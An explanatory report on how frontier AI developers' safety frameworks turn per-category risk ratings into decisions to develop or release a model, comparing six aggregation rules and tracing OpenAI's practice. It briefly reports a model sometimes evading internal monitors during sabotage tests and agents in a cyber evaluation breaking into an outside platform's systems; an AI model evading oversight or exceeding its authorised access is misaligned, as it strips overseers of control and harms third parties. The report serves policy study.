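# How AI developers' safety frameworks combine risk ratings into a decision to develop or release a model

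## What safety frameworks are and what they decide

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it assesses and responds to severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. *Scaling AI Safely*, an early review of such documents from the Federation of American Scientists, sets the threshold for severe harm at "devastating consequences for vast numbers of people".

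According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act with a high degree of autonomy. The developer assesses each of these risk categories separately. The resulting ratings affect whether the developer continues training the model, who may use it inside the company, how closely the developer guards its weights (the numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy), and whether the developer releases it. The developer therefore has to turn several ratings into a single decision about whether to release the model.

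### Thresholds, gates and ratings

Safety frameworks usually rely on capability thresholds. Each threshold describes a level of ability in one risk category, and the developer takes on stated duties once a model reaches it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and quotes an example from Anthropic. A model reaches the CBRN-3 threshold if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them.

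A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives a template in which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Other industries have set numerical thresholds. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable".

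AI developers have mostly not done this. Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as more principled, because they directly define how much harm is too much, but judge risk estimates for AI too unreliable to settle a decision. They recommend defining risk thresholds, using them to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds for now. The *Issue Brief* on thresholds from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes capability thresholds as the most common kind and lists the use of different thresholds together among the open questions.

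How a framework expresses risk affects whether its ratings can be combined. Two risk estimates in the same unit, such as expected deaths per year, can in principle be added together, but a "High" in biology and a "High" in cybersecurity have no common unit.

A gate is a rule that forbids a step (further development, internal use or release) until a stated condition is met. For example, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) forbids releasing a model with "High" capability in any category until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm.

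Some frameworks rate a model twice, once without its safeguards (the pre-mitigation rating) and once with them (the post-mitigation rating). For example, a model that tells anyone who asks how to produce a pathogen might rate "high" before mitigation and "medium" after its developer trains it to refuse and adds a filter to screen its answers.

Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, such as the chance that a persistent user still gets past the model's refusals. It can be assessed for each hazard or for the system as a whole, and the EU AI Act covers both for the systems it classes as high-risk, as Koessler and colleagues point out in a footnote.

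### One model from threat model to release

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and published enough about it for an outsider to follow the steps.

The work begins with a threat model, which describes who or what could cause which harm, and how. OpenAI writes one for each category it tracks: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models, and the company sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, to match them. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from start to finish when given only a general goal.

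On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it then evaluated the model further. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model must build exploits from known vulnerabilities. Because Astra's training data might have included the answers, OpenAI built a new set of tasks from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days in the process. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer, and it gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

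From all this evidence, OpenAI gave the model a single cybersecurity rating of Critical, the first time it had given a model that rating. No single score determined the rating. For instance, the perfect result on ExploitBench could not satisfy the first condition by itself, because that test starts from known flaws.

A Critical rating imposes requirements during development as well as before release. OpenAI identified two ways Astra could cause severe harm: a malicious user could misuse it, or it could act without authorisation. To guard against malicious users, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, used classifiers to screen for abuse, and checked for misuse afterwards. It also limited the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6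 Sol. OpenAI relied on training to prevent unauthorised action, along with monitors that check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop its work.

It had also slowed development. In July, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and delayed one large training run until 28 August.

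Some risk remained. The model on its own let through 8.5% of the jailbreak requests, leaving the other layers to catch them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did, and that it could sometimes evade the internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI still concluded on 1 September that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and released the model two days later. People at the company made that judgement, and *Path to Astra* contains no formula for deriving it from the refusal rate, the monitoring results and the browser exploit.

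It is harder to tell who makes these decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a post from November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before external release. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The word "may" leaves it unclear which determinations reach either body. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, found that the updated frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack clear decision authority.

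### From one policy to twelve

The idea dates from September 2023, when METR, then called ARC Evals, described responsible scaling policies. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) defines such a policy as one that specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protective measures, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue deploying or scaling up. METR wanted each policy to cover limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability.

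METR's examples consider one danger at a time. For instance, if a model could walk a would-be terrorist through making a bioweapon, the developer should make sure that users cannot get that help and that nobody can steal the weights. If it cannot keep users from getting that help, it should not deploy the model, even internally. If it cannot secure the weights, it should protect them as well as it can and build no more models of that kind until its security improves. METR also allowed that a developer might in some scenarios keep scaling if it considers the risk from its rivals' scaling unacceptably high and has exhausted other remedies. It would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its scaling is no longer safe.

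Anthropic had published the first such policy a few days before METR's post, and credited ARC Evals with the inspiration. The policy assigned each model a single AI Safety Level covering both misuse and autonomy, a system loosely based on the American biosafety levels for laboratories. Anthropic's board approved the policy and reserved the right to approve changes. OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, which rated models in four categories and used the worst rating as the overall rating.

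Governments took up the idea at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The text, the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is specific about thresholds. Signatories promised to:

- set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", explain how they chose them, and give examples;
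- assess whether a model has breached a threshold and monitor how close it is;
- develop and deploy further only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds;
- in the extreme, not develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation can keep the risks below them.

This commitment makes developing or releasing a model conditional on residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards, rather than on raw capability. Each company may define its thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards, deployment context or other factors, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has breached them. None of the eight commitments specifies whether a signatory should compare each risk with its own threshold or all risks together with a common one.

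Four more companies have signed since. By the latest counts, twelve companies have published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The number more than doubled in a year, according to MLex's *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025). According to METR's list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six signatories had published nothing of the kind by December 2025, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI on devices. These counts date from late 2025, and California has required large developers to publish a framework since January 2026, so the number may now be higher.

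Some frameworks lack parts that others have. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Frameworks also change, so any description of what one requires needs a version or a date. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 to 3.4, and in August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework, as the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported.

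### Three things a developer can combine

A developer may combine evidence within one risk category. OpenAI combined benchmark scores and expert assessments to rate Astra Critical in cybersecurity. The definition of Critical, which a model can meet through either of two conditions, is also a rule for combining evidence within one category. It sets what counts as a dangerous level of cyber ability and does not apply to biology.

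A developer may also combine safeguards. OpenAI describes "defense in depth", in which sandboxes, monitoring, alignment training and other controls overlap so that if one layer fails another may hold. At each stage the company evaluates whether "the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". A developer would have to make this judgement about its defences even if it tracked only one danger.

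This report is about a separate step, combining ratings across categories. An aggregation rule is a stated rule that turns ratings from several categories into one rating or one decision for the whole model. Suppose a model is just below the threshold in biology, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Even if the evidence in each category is sound and the safeguards suit each danger taken alone, that doesn't settle whether the model as a whole is fit for release. Being just below three thresholds might be no worse than being just below one, or the model might be able to do a good deal of harm by using the three abilities together.

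An aggregation rule combines ratings from different risk categories. A company can have elaborate procedures for weighing evidence and layering safeguards without having such a rule, though these procedures are easily mistaken for one. For example, OpenAI uses the word "combined" for both its tests of Astra and its layers of protection, but neither passage refers to combining ratings from different categories.

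Without such a rule, a company may check each category's gate in turn and compute no overall rating, or it may use holistic judgement, weighing all the evidence without a formula fixed in advance. Holistic judgement is much harder for outsiders to anticipate, and the frameworks are already hard to interpret. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve and found their commitments so vague that it is difficult to predict what a company will decide or to determine afterwards whether it kept them.

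## Six ways to combine separate risk ratings

A developer that has rated a model in several risk categories can turn the ratings into a decision in six main ways. It can check each category on its own, take the worst rating, watch for dangerous combinations, compute a weighted score, add up probabilities or expected harm, or judge the evidence as a whole. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that developers tend to use their frameworks to decide whether each individual risk is acceptable, while the criteria for accepting the total risk are "often absent or left implicit".

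In a framework with n risk categories, rᵢ is the rating in category i and tᵢ is the limit, the highest rating at which the developer may take the next step, such as release. The examples use two invented models, each rated low, medium, high or critical in biology, cybersecurity and autonomy, with a limit of medium in each category. Model A is rated medium in all three. Model B is rated critical in cybersecurity and low in the other two.

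### Separate category gates

With separate category gates, a model passes if

r₁ ≤ t₁ and r₂ ≤ t₂ and … and rₙ ≤ tₙ.

The inputs are one rating and one limit per category, and the output is a pass or a fail for each of the n categories. Model A passes all three gates, and Model B fails in cybersecurity.

The developer never has to compare one category with another. It can rate biology on three levels and cybersecurity on five without saying whether "high" means the same amount of danger in both.

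The list becomes a single decision only if the framework also has a rule that one failure stops the whole model. A developer whose model fails in cybersecurity could instead release it with the hacking-related functions switched off. The formula above assumes that a single unacceptable risk should make a model's overall risk unacceptable, but Ziosi and colleagues regard this as unclear.

Gates cannot tell a model that is exactly at its limit in every category from one that is harmless in all of them.

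### The highest-category rule

The highest-category rule gives the whole model its worst rating:

R = max(r₁, …, rₙ).

This rule combines ratings on a common scale into a single rating R, which the developer compares with a single limit t. OpenAI adopted it in 2023. Model A passes with R = medium, while Model B fails with R = critical.

These are the same verdicts that the separate gates gave, and it is easy to prove that this always happens when every gate has the same limit. Suppose that R is at or below t. No rating exceeds the highest one, so every rᵢ is at or below t. Conversely, suppose that every rᵢ is at or below t. The highest rating is one of the rᵢ, so R is at or below t too. Therefore

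max(r₁, …, rₙ) ≤ t exactly when rᵢ ≤ t for every i.

A highest-category rule with one common limit blocks the same models as separate gates at that limit. If a developer drops its overall rating but keeps the same limit in every category, that change alone doesn't make release easier.

The equivalence no longer holds when the limits differ. Suppose the limit is low in biology and medium in cybersecurity. A model rated low in biology and medium in cybersecurity passes both gates, but a model with those ratings swapped fails in biology. Both models have R = medium, so no single limit on R can pass one and block the other. The developer could redefine the levels so that "high" begins just above each category's limit, but the common scale would then show where the developer set its limits rather than how dangerous the model is.

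Duties can also differ by category. A developer might want filters on the model's answers when the biology rating is high, and tighter security around the weights when the AI self-improvement rating is high. Staff can't tell from an overall rating of "high" which of these to put in place. If the framework attaches both duties to R, a model rated high in only one category also incurs the duty meant for the other.

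The overall rating also matters if the developer uses it for reporting. A single word is easy to publish and compare across models, but a model rated high in one category gets the same word as a model rated high in four. With separate gates, the reader gets a list of ratings, which is longer but shows which categories are high.

### Joint conditions

A joint condition applies only if two or more things are true together, for example

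r₁ ≥ s₁ and r₂ ≥ s₂,

where s₁ and s₂ are the levels at which each rating starts to count. The inputs can also include circumstances, such as whether the model has access to the internet. The output is a yes or a no: either the combination is present, and the framework's duties follow, or it is absent.

Such a rule can catch dangers that the highest-category rule misses. Suppose "medium" in cybersecurity means that Model A can break into poorly defended systems while a person picks the targets and passes on the results, and "medium" in autonomy means that it can plan and carry out several days of work unsupervised. Neither ability is alarming alone, but a model with both might pick its own targets and attack thousands of poorly defended systems in a week. The highest-category rule would still allow this model, because its highest rating is medium. Lowering the limit on R to block it would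 also block a model that is medium in cybersecurity and low in everything else.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about its own eight risk categories. The categories overlap, because an attacker could use a highly autonomous model to help with a cyberattack. The paper recommends that developers evaluate how capabilities interact as well as how strong each one is.

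*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) sets out a procedure in which assessors examine an AI system's properties in pairs, such as a capability and an area of knowledge. For each pair, they ask whether the combination creates a path to harm that neither property creates alone, amplifies an existing risk, or changes the nature of the risk. Some risks arise only when three properties combine. In one of the paper's examples, advanced logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a system together allow sophisticated attack planning that no two of them would allow.

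The number of combinations to check grows quickly with the number of risk categories. Four categories form 11 combinations (six pairs, four triples and one set of four), and ten categories form 1,013. For combinations of three or more, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* therefore recommends working from a catalogue of known and imagined threats. A framework that relies on joint conditions will miss any combination it doesn't list.

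Joint conditions can also make a framework more lenient. If a framework forbids release only when cybersecurity and autonomy are both rated high, Model B passes because its autonomy rating is low. A joint condition adds protection when it supplements the separate gates and applies at lower risk levels than they do. If it replaces them, a model that is extremely dangerous in one respect can still be released.

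### Weighted scores

A weighted score is

S = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ,

where the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1. The developer supplies a numerical score and a weight for each category, and gets one number to compare with a limit. With equal weights, S is the ordinary average. Ziosi and colleagues count weighted sums among the simpler methods of traditional risk management, in which an assessor can give extra weight to the hazards that matter most in a given setting.

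Suppose the developer scores the four levels from 1 to 4 and sets the limit for the average at 2. Model A scores (2 + 2 + 2)/3 = 2 and passes. Model B is critical in cybersecurity but also passes, because its low scores in the other two categories bring its average down to (1 + 4 + 1)/3 = 2. If the developer adds a fourth category in which Model B is harmless, the average falls to 7/4 = 1.75, even though the model's cybersecurity risk has not changed.

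Changing the weights doesn't solve this. If a model scores 4 in a category with weight w and 1 in all the others, its total is 4w + (1 − w) = 1 + 3w. This exceeds the limit of 2 only if w is more than 1/3. Three or more weights that add up to 1 cannot all be more than 1/3, so in at least one category a model can be critical and still pass. The developer could lower the limit until every such model fails, but Model A would then fail too, even though it is within the limit in every category.

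Some schemes record the worst score as well as the average. Under *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which is meant for AI agents that organisations build for internal use, an assessor scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions and averages the scores for the dimensions that apply. The assessor also records the highest score, which helps determine the final risk tier. An agent with eleven 1s and one 3 would have an average of about 1.17 and a highest score of 3.

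Another option is a geometric mean, which multiplies scores instead of adding them. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) uses the formula

score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w,

where s is the model's safety score and c is its score on a general capability index. The person using the dashboard chooses w. At w = 0, capability doesn't count, and at w = 1 nothing else does.

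A low score reduces a geometric mean more than it reduces an ordinary average. If s is 10, 100 − c is 90 and w is one half, the geometric mean is 30 and the ordinary average is 50. A good score can still partly make up for a bad one, since two scores of 30 also give a geometric mean of 30.

The same dashboard's "worst-case" setting is also partly an average. It takes the model's lowest score on each test item and averages these scores over a group of items. A model whose lowest scores were 100 on nine items and 0 on a tenth would still get 90.

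*Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (2022) compares this sort of summary to a course grade and warns that, at worst, it hides critical information. The warning is about summarizing several measurements of one kind of risk, such as several tests of a model's fairness. It applies more strongly to combining ratings for biology and cybersecurity risks, which have less in common than two fairness tests.

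### Why labels cannot be added or averaged

The averages above depend on replacing words with numbers. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) uses S. S. Stevens's classification of scales to explain why this is difficult. A nominal scale only distinguishes categories, such as apples and pears. An ordinal scale also ranks them, as school grades do. On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, differences are also meaningful, and on a ratio scale, such as weight or probability, ratios are too.

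Low, medium, high and critical form an ordinal scale. Critical is worse than high and high is worse than medium, but nothing in the labels fixes how much worse. Any numbers that rise from low to critical therefore represent them equally well, and the choice of numbers can decide which model comes out worse:

| Numbers for low, medium, high, critical | Average of Model A | Average of Model B | Worse model |
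|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 2 | neither |
| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 2 | 3.33 | B |
| 1, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 2.33 | A |

The ratings are the same in all three rows. The highest-category rule avoids this problem because Model B's critical rating outranks Model A's medium ratings, whatever numbers represent them. It still requires the developer to decide that "high" in biology and "high" in cybersecurity belong on the same level.

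Krisper points out that people would hesitate to multiply "high" by "moderate" but readily multiply the ratings once they are written as 3 and 2. His survey lists scales that start at 0, scales centred on 0, evenly spaced scales and exponential scales, and he finds that designers choose between them mostly for convenience.

Most of the evidence on what goes wrong comes from risk matrices, which are tables that turn a frequency rating and a severity rating into a priority. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) analysed them mathematically and found that if two hazards are picked at random, a typical matrix can reliably show which is worse in only a small share of cases, for example under 10%. A matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes, or a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. When frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, it can be "worse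 than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random. Two users can also give the same risk opposite ratings. Cox advised using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements behind them.

Krisper gives an example of the reversal. A car leaks half a litre of oil every week, and a plane leaks 100 litres every half-year. On his four-point scales, the car gets 2 for impact and 3 for frequency, and the plane gets 4 for impact and 1 for frequency. Multiplication gives the car 6 and the plane 4. But the plane leaks 200 litres a year and the car only 26. (Krisper puts the car's figure at about 100, which looks like a slip, and the correct figure makes his point stronger.)

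Cox and Krisper discuss combining the frequency and severity of one hazard, whereas a safety framework has to combine ratings for different hazards. The arithmetic goes wrong for the same reason in both cases. The error may be worse across categories if their levels are spaced differently. If each step in biology means ten times as many deaths, while each step in cybersecurity means a fixed extra amount of damage, a sum of scores counts the two steps equally.

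### Summed probability or expected harm

Probabilities are on a ratio scale, so developers can calculate with them. For each category i, the input is the probability pᵢ that the model causes severe harm within a stated period. The output is the probability of at least one such event.

A developer might obtain each pᵢ by breaking a scenario into steps. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* gives a simplified example, in which assessors multiply the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that harm occurs if someone misuses it. With invented values of 90%, 10% and 10%, the result is 0.9%.

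Suppose a developer arrives at a yearly chance of 0.9% in each of four categories, and has set a limit of 1% for each. Every category passes. The chance of at least one severe event in the year depends on how the events are related:

| Relation between the four events | Chance of at least one | Limit of 2% on the total |
|---|---|---|
| They always coincide | 0.9% | respected |
| They form two independent pairs, and the events in each pair always coincide | 1.79% | respected |
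| They are independent | 3.55% | breached |
| They are mutually exclusive | 3.6% | breached |

Each event has a 0.991 chance of not occurring. If the four events are independent, the chance that none occurs is 0.991⁴, or about 0.9645, so the chance of at least one is about 3.55%. If the events are instead mutually exclusive, meaning no two can happen in the same year, their probabilities add up to 3.6%.

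The four separate figures therefore cannot tell the developer whether the total breaches a 2% limit. They only set bounds on it:

max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P(at least one) ≤ p₁ + … + pₙ.

The total probability is at least the highest single probability and at most the sum of them all. A cautious developer could use the sum and limit each of the four categories to 0.5%, which keeps the total at or below 2% however the events are related.

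The events are unlikely to be fully independent. For example, theft of a model's weights could enable misuse in both biology and cybersecurity. Krisper considers neglected correlations one of the most overlooked problems with risk matrices, and notes that ordinal levels are too coarse for anyone to detect or correct them. A developer with numerical probabilities can at least state an assumption about how the events are related and test what happens if it is wrong.

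Expected harm takes severity into account as well:

E = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + … + pₙhₙ,

where hᵢ is the size of the harm if it occurs. This total is correct whether or not the events are independent, as long as the harms themselves add up. They may not. A cyberattack that shuts hospitals would kill more people during an epidemic than at another time, and the formula would need an extra term for the combination. Expected harm also treats a 0.9% chance of 1,000 deaths and a 0.0009% chance of one million deaths as equal, since both come to nine expected deaths. Many people would want a stricter limit on the second.

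A limit on the total permits trades that separate gates forbid. The developer in the example could cut its cybersecurity risk from 0.9% to 0.1%, let its biology risk rise to 1.7%, and keep the same total. Traditional risk management sometimes accepts such trades. Ziosi and colleagues cite the principle "globally at least equivalent", by which a risk may be acceptable if the organisation has achieved an equal or greater reduction elsewhere. The trade may still be unfair, because the people who gain from better cybersecurity may not be the people a biological attack would harm.

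The result also depends on how the developer divides risks into categories. Suppose a framework rates "chemical and biological" as medium, with a score of 2, and then splits it into two categories that are both medium. The sum of scores rises by 2, although the model is the same. The highest rating stays the same. It would also stay the same if one of the new categories were low, provided the developer had rated the combined category by its more dangerous part.

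Splitting a risk category can lower the highest probability without changing the total. If a category with a 0.9% chance of severe harm is split into two mutually exclusive scenarios at 0.45% each, the sum is still 0.9%, but both new categories pass a 0.5% limit that the original failed. Koessler and colleagues therefore argue that limits on narrower categories should be stricter, as they were in American rocket-launch rules before a single combined limit replaced them. Overlapping categories can also make the sum too high, because an autonomous cyberattack may be counted under both cybersecurity and autonomy.

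All of this requires reliable risk estimates, which developers mostly do not have. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* has assessors sort likelihoods into broad bands to avoid false precision, and the highest-likelihood band runs from odds of 1:1 to 1:10. If the true risk in each of the four categories could be between 0.1% and 1%, the sum could be between 0.4% and 4%, so a developer could not tell whether it exceeded a limit of 2%.

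Ziosi and colleagues add that there is no relevant historical record from which to estimate the probability of loss of control, and that numbers are a poor measure of harms such as discrimination. Calculating expected harm also requires a common unit. To add deaths to stolen money or lost privacy, a developer has to decide how much each is worth relative to the others, and it would have to defend those values to the public.

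### Holistic judgement

In a holistic judgement, decision-makers consider the ratings and can also consider the uncertainty in each one, the strength of the safeguards, the benefits of the model and what competitors are about to release. They reach a decision without using a formula and may give written reasons for it.

This flexibility is useful in the cases that the formulas handle worst. A committee can notice that Model A's two medium abilities form a dangerous pair even if no joint condition mentions them. It can allow for a rating that rests on one poor test, or for two categories that depend on the same safeguard. It can also respond to four risks just under their limits without claiming to know their exact probabilities.

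But the committee can also decide what it wants to do and then weigh the evidence to fit. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies have strong incentives to argue in hindsight that a risk is acceptable, and they see setting limits in advance as a way to prevent this. With a formula, the company has to change a rating, a weight or a limit to get a different answer, and that change can leave a record. In a holistic process, the same ratings can lead to release one month and refusal the next without leaving such a record.

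If any of the other five methods blocks one model, it also blocks any model whose ratings are at least as bad in every category, provided that the limits, the weights and the assumed relation between the events stay the same. A committee using holistic judgement may release the worse-rated model, and it may have a good reason, such as better safeguards.

A developer can combine a formula with judgement, using the formula to determine who has to make a judgement and when. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a risk threshold could oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run further tests, without settling the decision. The board might be able to veto the release, or the company might need the board's permission to go ahead.

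## OpenAI's highest-category rule, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework was in force from 18 December 2023 to 15 April 2025. Under it, the company rated models such as GPT-4o and o1 in four risk categories and used the highest of the four ratings as each model's overall rating.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) deals with catastrophic risk, meaning any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or could kill or severely harm many people. OpenAI tracked cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy, and defined four levels in each. Low meant that the danger was not yet a significant problem. The other three levels, slightly shortened, were:

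| Category | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes attackers much more productive at key tasks, e.g. saves more than half their time | Builds high-value exploits against hardened targets without human help, or carries out a whole operation from a detailed plan | Builds working zero-day exploits of every severity across all software without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks given only a general goal |
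| CBRN | Gives existing experts meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a new threat, or anyone with basic training to create a threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or anyone at all to create a known one, or does the engineering or synthesis itself |
| Persuasion | Writes as persuasively as a typical person, e.g. the author of an op-ed | Matches someone able to change opinion across a whole country | Convinces almost anyone to act against their own interests |
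| Model autonomy | Completes varied chains of actions and acquires resources, or does well-specified coding tasks on a small codebase | Does open-ended, novel machine-learning work that is a significant step towards self-improvement | Survives and copies itself unaided, or steals its own weights, or does AI research fully autonomously |

A highest-category rule treats the same rating as equally serious in every category. OpenAI justified each level only within its own category. It set the high threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks where it did because letting people with basic training create such weapons would be "a major increase in accessibility". It did not argue that this is as serious as a high rating for persuasion, which describes a model that can change opinion across a country. It also called its thresholds "speculative".

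### The scorecard and the three baselines

OpenAI planned to rate every model twice in each category. For the pre-mitigation rating, staff would look for the worst case they knew how to produce. Working without safeguards, they would test the base model with prompts written for the purpose and test versions fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse. They would repeat these tests as often as needed, including whenever the effective computing power behind the model more than doubled. For the post-mitigation rating, they would run the same tests on the model with its safeguards in place.

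The results would go into a scorecard with one row per category and separate columns for the ratings before and after mitigation. OpenAI published a made-up example in which persuasion and autonomy are medium before mitigation and low after it, and everything else is low in both columns. The example also has a fifth row, "Unknown Unknowns", for dangers that nobody has identified yet, but no row for the model as a whole.

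Three "safety baselines" connected the ratings to decisions:

- **Security.** If the pre-mitigation rating reaches high in any category, OpenAI hardens its security so that nobody can get around its safeguards by stealing the model.
- **Deployment.** OpenAI deploys only models with a post-mitigation score of medium or below.
- **Development.** OpenAI develops a model further only if its post-mitigation score is high or below. Work that makes the model safer may continue.

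Suppose a model is rated critical in cybersecurity before mitigation, high after it, and low in every other category. OpenAI must tighten security and can keep developing the model, but it cannot release it. If better safeguards lower the cybersecurity rating to medium, OpenAI can also release the model. OpenAI noted that releasing a model only to trusted parties could count as a mitigation, so the safeguards do not have to change the model itself.

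OpenAI had the same duties whether it forecast that a model would reach high or critical or tests showed that it had, because some safeguards take months to build. A critical pre-mitigation rating in any category also called for "dependable evidence" that the model would not start critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to.

At first, all of this was only a plan. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the framework's beta version "clearly underspecified" because its tests were only illustrations and OpenAI had not yet launched the scorecard.

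### Where OpenAI stated the rule

In the beta, a rise in any one category is enough to trigger OpenAI's commitments. The company explained that abilities in different fields may not improve at the same rate, so waiting for all four categories to rise would be less safe. A separate threshold for each category works the same way without an overall rating.

The printed beta never defines a model's overall rating as its worst category rating, though two passages come close. One refers to models with "a post-mitigation score", as if each had only one, and the development baseline requires "the overall post-mitigation risk" to come back down to high. But "overall" may simply mean the risk left after all the safeguards. The specimen scorecard uses the word that way in the heading of its post-mitigation column, where staff are supposed to give the "overall risk level after mitigations are in place"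 separately for each category.

The beta's two worked examples don't use an overall rating either, and each considers only one of the four risk categories. In the first, a newly trained model rates high in persuasion. OpenAI holds back its release and strengthens security against thieves, who would probably include foreign disinformation groups. It releases the model once safeguards have reduced the persuasion rating to medium and an outside auditor, if OpenAI can find a qualified one, has confirmed the result. In the second, staff discover a better prompting technique and now expect a future model to reach critical in cybersecurity within six months. OpenAI stops training that model until it has safeguards that will keep the risk "in cybersecurity" at high or below.

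Eight months later, OpenAI stated the rule explicitly in its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the safety report published with the model. The card says a model's overall risk is "determined by the highest risk across all categories". OpenAI attributed this rule to the Preparedness Framework, although the framework had only implied it.

### GPT-4o

GPT-4o, which can take in and produce text, images and audio, did badly at most of the dangerous tasks. OpenAI gave it 172 hacking challenges, with ten attempts at each, and it solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. It failed all 100 trials of a test in which it had to copy itself and keep itself running, although it managed some of the steps. OpenAI rated the model low in cybersecurity and model autonomy. It also rated the model low for biological threats, the part of the CBRN category that the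 card covers.

GPT-4o's rating for persuasion was less clear. OpenAI, which had set the thresholds in advance, measured how far GPT-4o's articles and chatbots shifted people's opinions on political topics and compared them with articles by professional writers. The model was no more persuasive than the professionals overall, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons, which put its text marginally into medium risk.

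A separate study tested the model's voice with more than 3,800 participants. Its audio clips shifted opinion 78% as much as clips by humans did, and its conversations 65% as much as conversations with humans. OpenAI rated voice low risk but text higher, and used the text rating for persuasion as a whole. It therefore took the worse result within persuasion before comparing persuasion with other categories.

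OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended "borderline medium" for persuasion and low for the rest. The rule then gives

R = max(low, low, medium, low) = medium.

Under this rule, a borderline rating counts the same as any other rating in its category. If GPT-4o had done slightly worse against professional writers, its overall rating might have been low.

It would have made no difference to the release decision, because the group was rating the model before mitigation and a medium rating was already within the limit for deployment.

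### o1 and o3-mini

In December 2024, OpenAI (2024) published the system card for o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. The card explains how test results become a rating in each category. Staff use "indicators", which link scores on particular tests to possible risk levels. When a model meets an indicator's threshold or seems close to it, the Safety Advisory Group examines the data further and decides the level. OpenAI applies the highest-category rule only after the categories have been rated.

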